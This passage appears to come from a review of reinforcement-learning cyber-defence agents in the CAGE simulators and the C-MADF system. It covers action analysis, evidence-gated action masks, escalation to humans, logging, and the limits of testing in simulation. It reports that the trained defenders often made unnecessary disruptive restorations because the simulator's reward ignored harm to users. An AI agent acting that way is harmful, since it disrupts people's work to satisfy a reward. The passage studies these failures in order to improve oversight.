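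The reward helps explain this behaviour. In CAGE Challenge 2, Restore is the only defensive action with a direct penalty, so a useless removal lowers the reward only when it takes the place of a better action. On a real machine, an unnecessary attempt to remove an intruder might close programs that people are using, but the simulator did not penalise this harm, so the agent had no incentive to avoid it.

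By contrast, about 65–70% of restorations were unnecessary because the intruder had only user-level access, and Remove would have worked just as well without the penalty. An analyst could, for example, require the defender to try Remove first in such cases. Training the agent further with a larger penalty for Restore might have the same effect, but the rule would be easier to check.

The method also revealed strengths in both defenders, which usually cleared an intruder from a machine within one or two steps. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have given the intruder full control at once. When not responding to a successful attack, Mindrake typically deployed another decoy, while Cardiffuni typically attempted a removal. Charts of single episodes showed these patterns, and counts across thousands of episodes showed whether they were typical.

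This kind of analysis avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations because it reports only what an action did. It does not show why the agent chose the action or what the agent would do after a different alert. It also needs the true state of every machine, which a simulator can provide but a security team does not have during an attack. Investigators could reconstruct parts of that state afterwards from disk images and logs.

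Claypoole and colleagues did not analyse MADDPG or MAPPO, but their method does not depend on the training algorithm. Applying it to CAGE Challenge 4 would be harder because five defenders act at once and many actions last several steps. It could still be used to count how many of MAPPO-GAT's restorations removed an intruder, which the downtime count does not measure, and to check Silva's false-positive count against the true state of the machines.

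Dividing a defender's job into named parts can make its records easier to understand. Silva cites work by Singh and colleagues (2024) that gives CAGE defenders separate policies for investigation and recovery and reports measures such as the share of clean machines and the number of false positives. A log can then show that a defender had switched to recovery when it restored a server, but the neural network that made each choice is still just as hard to interpret.

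### Requiring evidence before a disruptive action

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the order in which a defender may act. Their system, C-MADF, is meant to stop an agent from isolating a machine on the strength of a single ambiguous alert. It works in four stages:

1. A program estimates a causal graph from past network records. It starts by linking every pair of variables, such as login attempts and outgoing traffic, and removes a link if the two are statistically independent once other variables are taken into account. Further rules give the remaining links a direction.
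2. A second program combines this graph with a list of investigation stages written by people. The result is a map of permitted moves, for example from an alert to gathering evidence and from there to containment.
3. Two neural policies choose among the permitted actions. One favours stopping threats quickly, and the other favours caution and objects to disruptive actions with little evidence.
4. If the policies disagree strongly, or a score for the quality of the explanation is too low, the system passes the decision to a person.

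The system applies the map as an action mask, so an agent cannot jump from the first alert straight to declaring the threat resolved. This is a hard constraint on the order of the stages, but the system treats permitted links with low confidence as soft constraints, which trigger closer monitoring or human review instead of a ban. The map also cannot ensure that the evidence is correct or that a service stays up, so a defender could complete every required stage and still isolate the wrong server.

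The theoretical result reflects this limit. If the system has at most a 1% chance at each step of making a move that the true causal graph would not allow, a 20-step investigation contains at most 0.2 such moves on average. To use this bound, an engineer has to know the 1% figure, which depends on how much the estimated graph differs from the unknown true graph. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad state that their result does not replace exhaustive verification.

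In a test on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of labelled traffic from internet-connected devices, C-MADF classified each record as an attack or as harmless. It caught 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless records, compared with 8.4–11.2% for three other detection methods. This false-positive rate rose to 59.4% without the causal graph and to 21.2% without the cautious policy.

These results are good for a detector, but they give little evidence of how well the agent would defend a network. In a recorded dataset, the next record is the same whatever the agent does. Isolating a machine does not interrupt anyone's work, and blocking one route does not make the attacker try another. The test therefore could not measure downtime, the effect of a response on the attacker, or the value of acting in the right order.

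The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common attacks are. The reported precision and error rates imply that roughly 85% of the test records were attacks. At that proportion, 99.7% of the alarms were correct. If one record in 1,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, only about 5% of the alarms would be correct. A defender that isolated a machine after every alarm would then cause a great deal of disruption.

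C-MADF trains its policies with a form of deep Q-learning, so its results also do not show how MADDPG or MAPPO would perform with the same map. The mask could work with either algorithm, but for a team of agents the map would need to cover joint actions as well.

### Explanations that staff can act on

C-MADF's interface is designed to show an analyst the competing actions, the evidence for and against them, the disagreement between the two policies, and the expected benefit and cost of each action. This is closer to what an analyst needs during an incident than a chart of important inputs. For instance, an analyst who sees that the cautious policy selects collecting more evidence can decide whether there is time to do so.

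The score used to decide when to involve a person combines clarity, completeness and confidence. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad report that higher scores went with stronger evidence and closer agreement between the policies. Part of this result is true by construction, because the confidence score includes agreement between the policies. Two policies trained on similar data can also agree on a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest using different kinds of models for the two policies.

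The researchers did not test the interface with security staff. They propose measuring how quickly staff decide, how often they override the system and how much mental effort it demands. Those results could differ from the score, since a clear display may persuade a tired analyst to approve a bad action. Too many approval requests are also a problem, so the researchers suggest grouping related cases and limiting how many requests each analyst receives in a given period. If the limit delays a request, the system needs a safe default until an analyst responds.

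A useful record for a MAPPO team with budgets would start with facts that need no interpretation. Silva lists the information needed to determine why the safety components changed a decision: the proposed and executed actions, the reason for the change, the estimated risk and uncertainty, and the remaining budgets. With such a log, an analyst could establish, for example, that the policy proposed restoring a server and that the fallback blocked it because the team had used all 50 restorations. The log would not explain why the network proposed the restoration.

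### From a simulator to a live network

None of these studies measured how a learned team affects a live network. CAGE Challenge 4 is more realistic than CAGE Challenge 2 because it has several defenders, actions of different durations, randomly generated networks and a penalty when ordinary users cannot work. Events in it still happen in fixed steps, and restoring a machine always takes five steps. A real restoration may take minutes or hours, or fail and leave the machine unusable.

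Claypoole and colleagues also point out that CAGE Challenge 2 assumes that attacks are known and that effective ways to detect them exist. In a live network, a new attack may raise no alert, while a software update may make harmless activity look suspicious. A policy trained on simulated alerts learns how those alerts relate to intrusions in the simulator. If that relationship changes, the violation rate measured in simulation is no longer reliable, and neither are explanations based on the old relationship.

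The tests with new layouts and a learning attacker both took place in the same simulator, so they do not close these gaps. Silva cites recent work arguing that moving to real security operations also requires tests with continuous time and noisy data. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad call for tests on records from working networks and for exercises in which people attack the system.

An organisation could first let a trained team of agents observe its network and propose actions without carrying them out. Staff could then count the unnecessary restorations it proposed, check whether its proposals would exceed the budgets and find out whether its explanations helped them. This would be safer than giving the team control and more realistic than a simulator. But without carrying out a proposed restoration, staff cannot tell whether it would have removed the intruder, how long the service would have been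 down or what the intruder would have done next.
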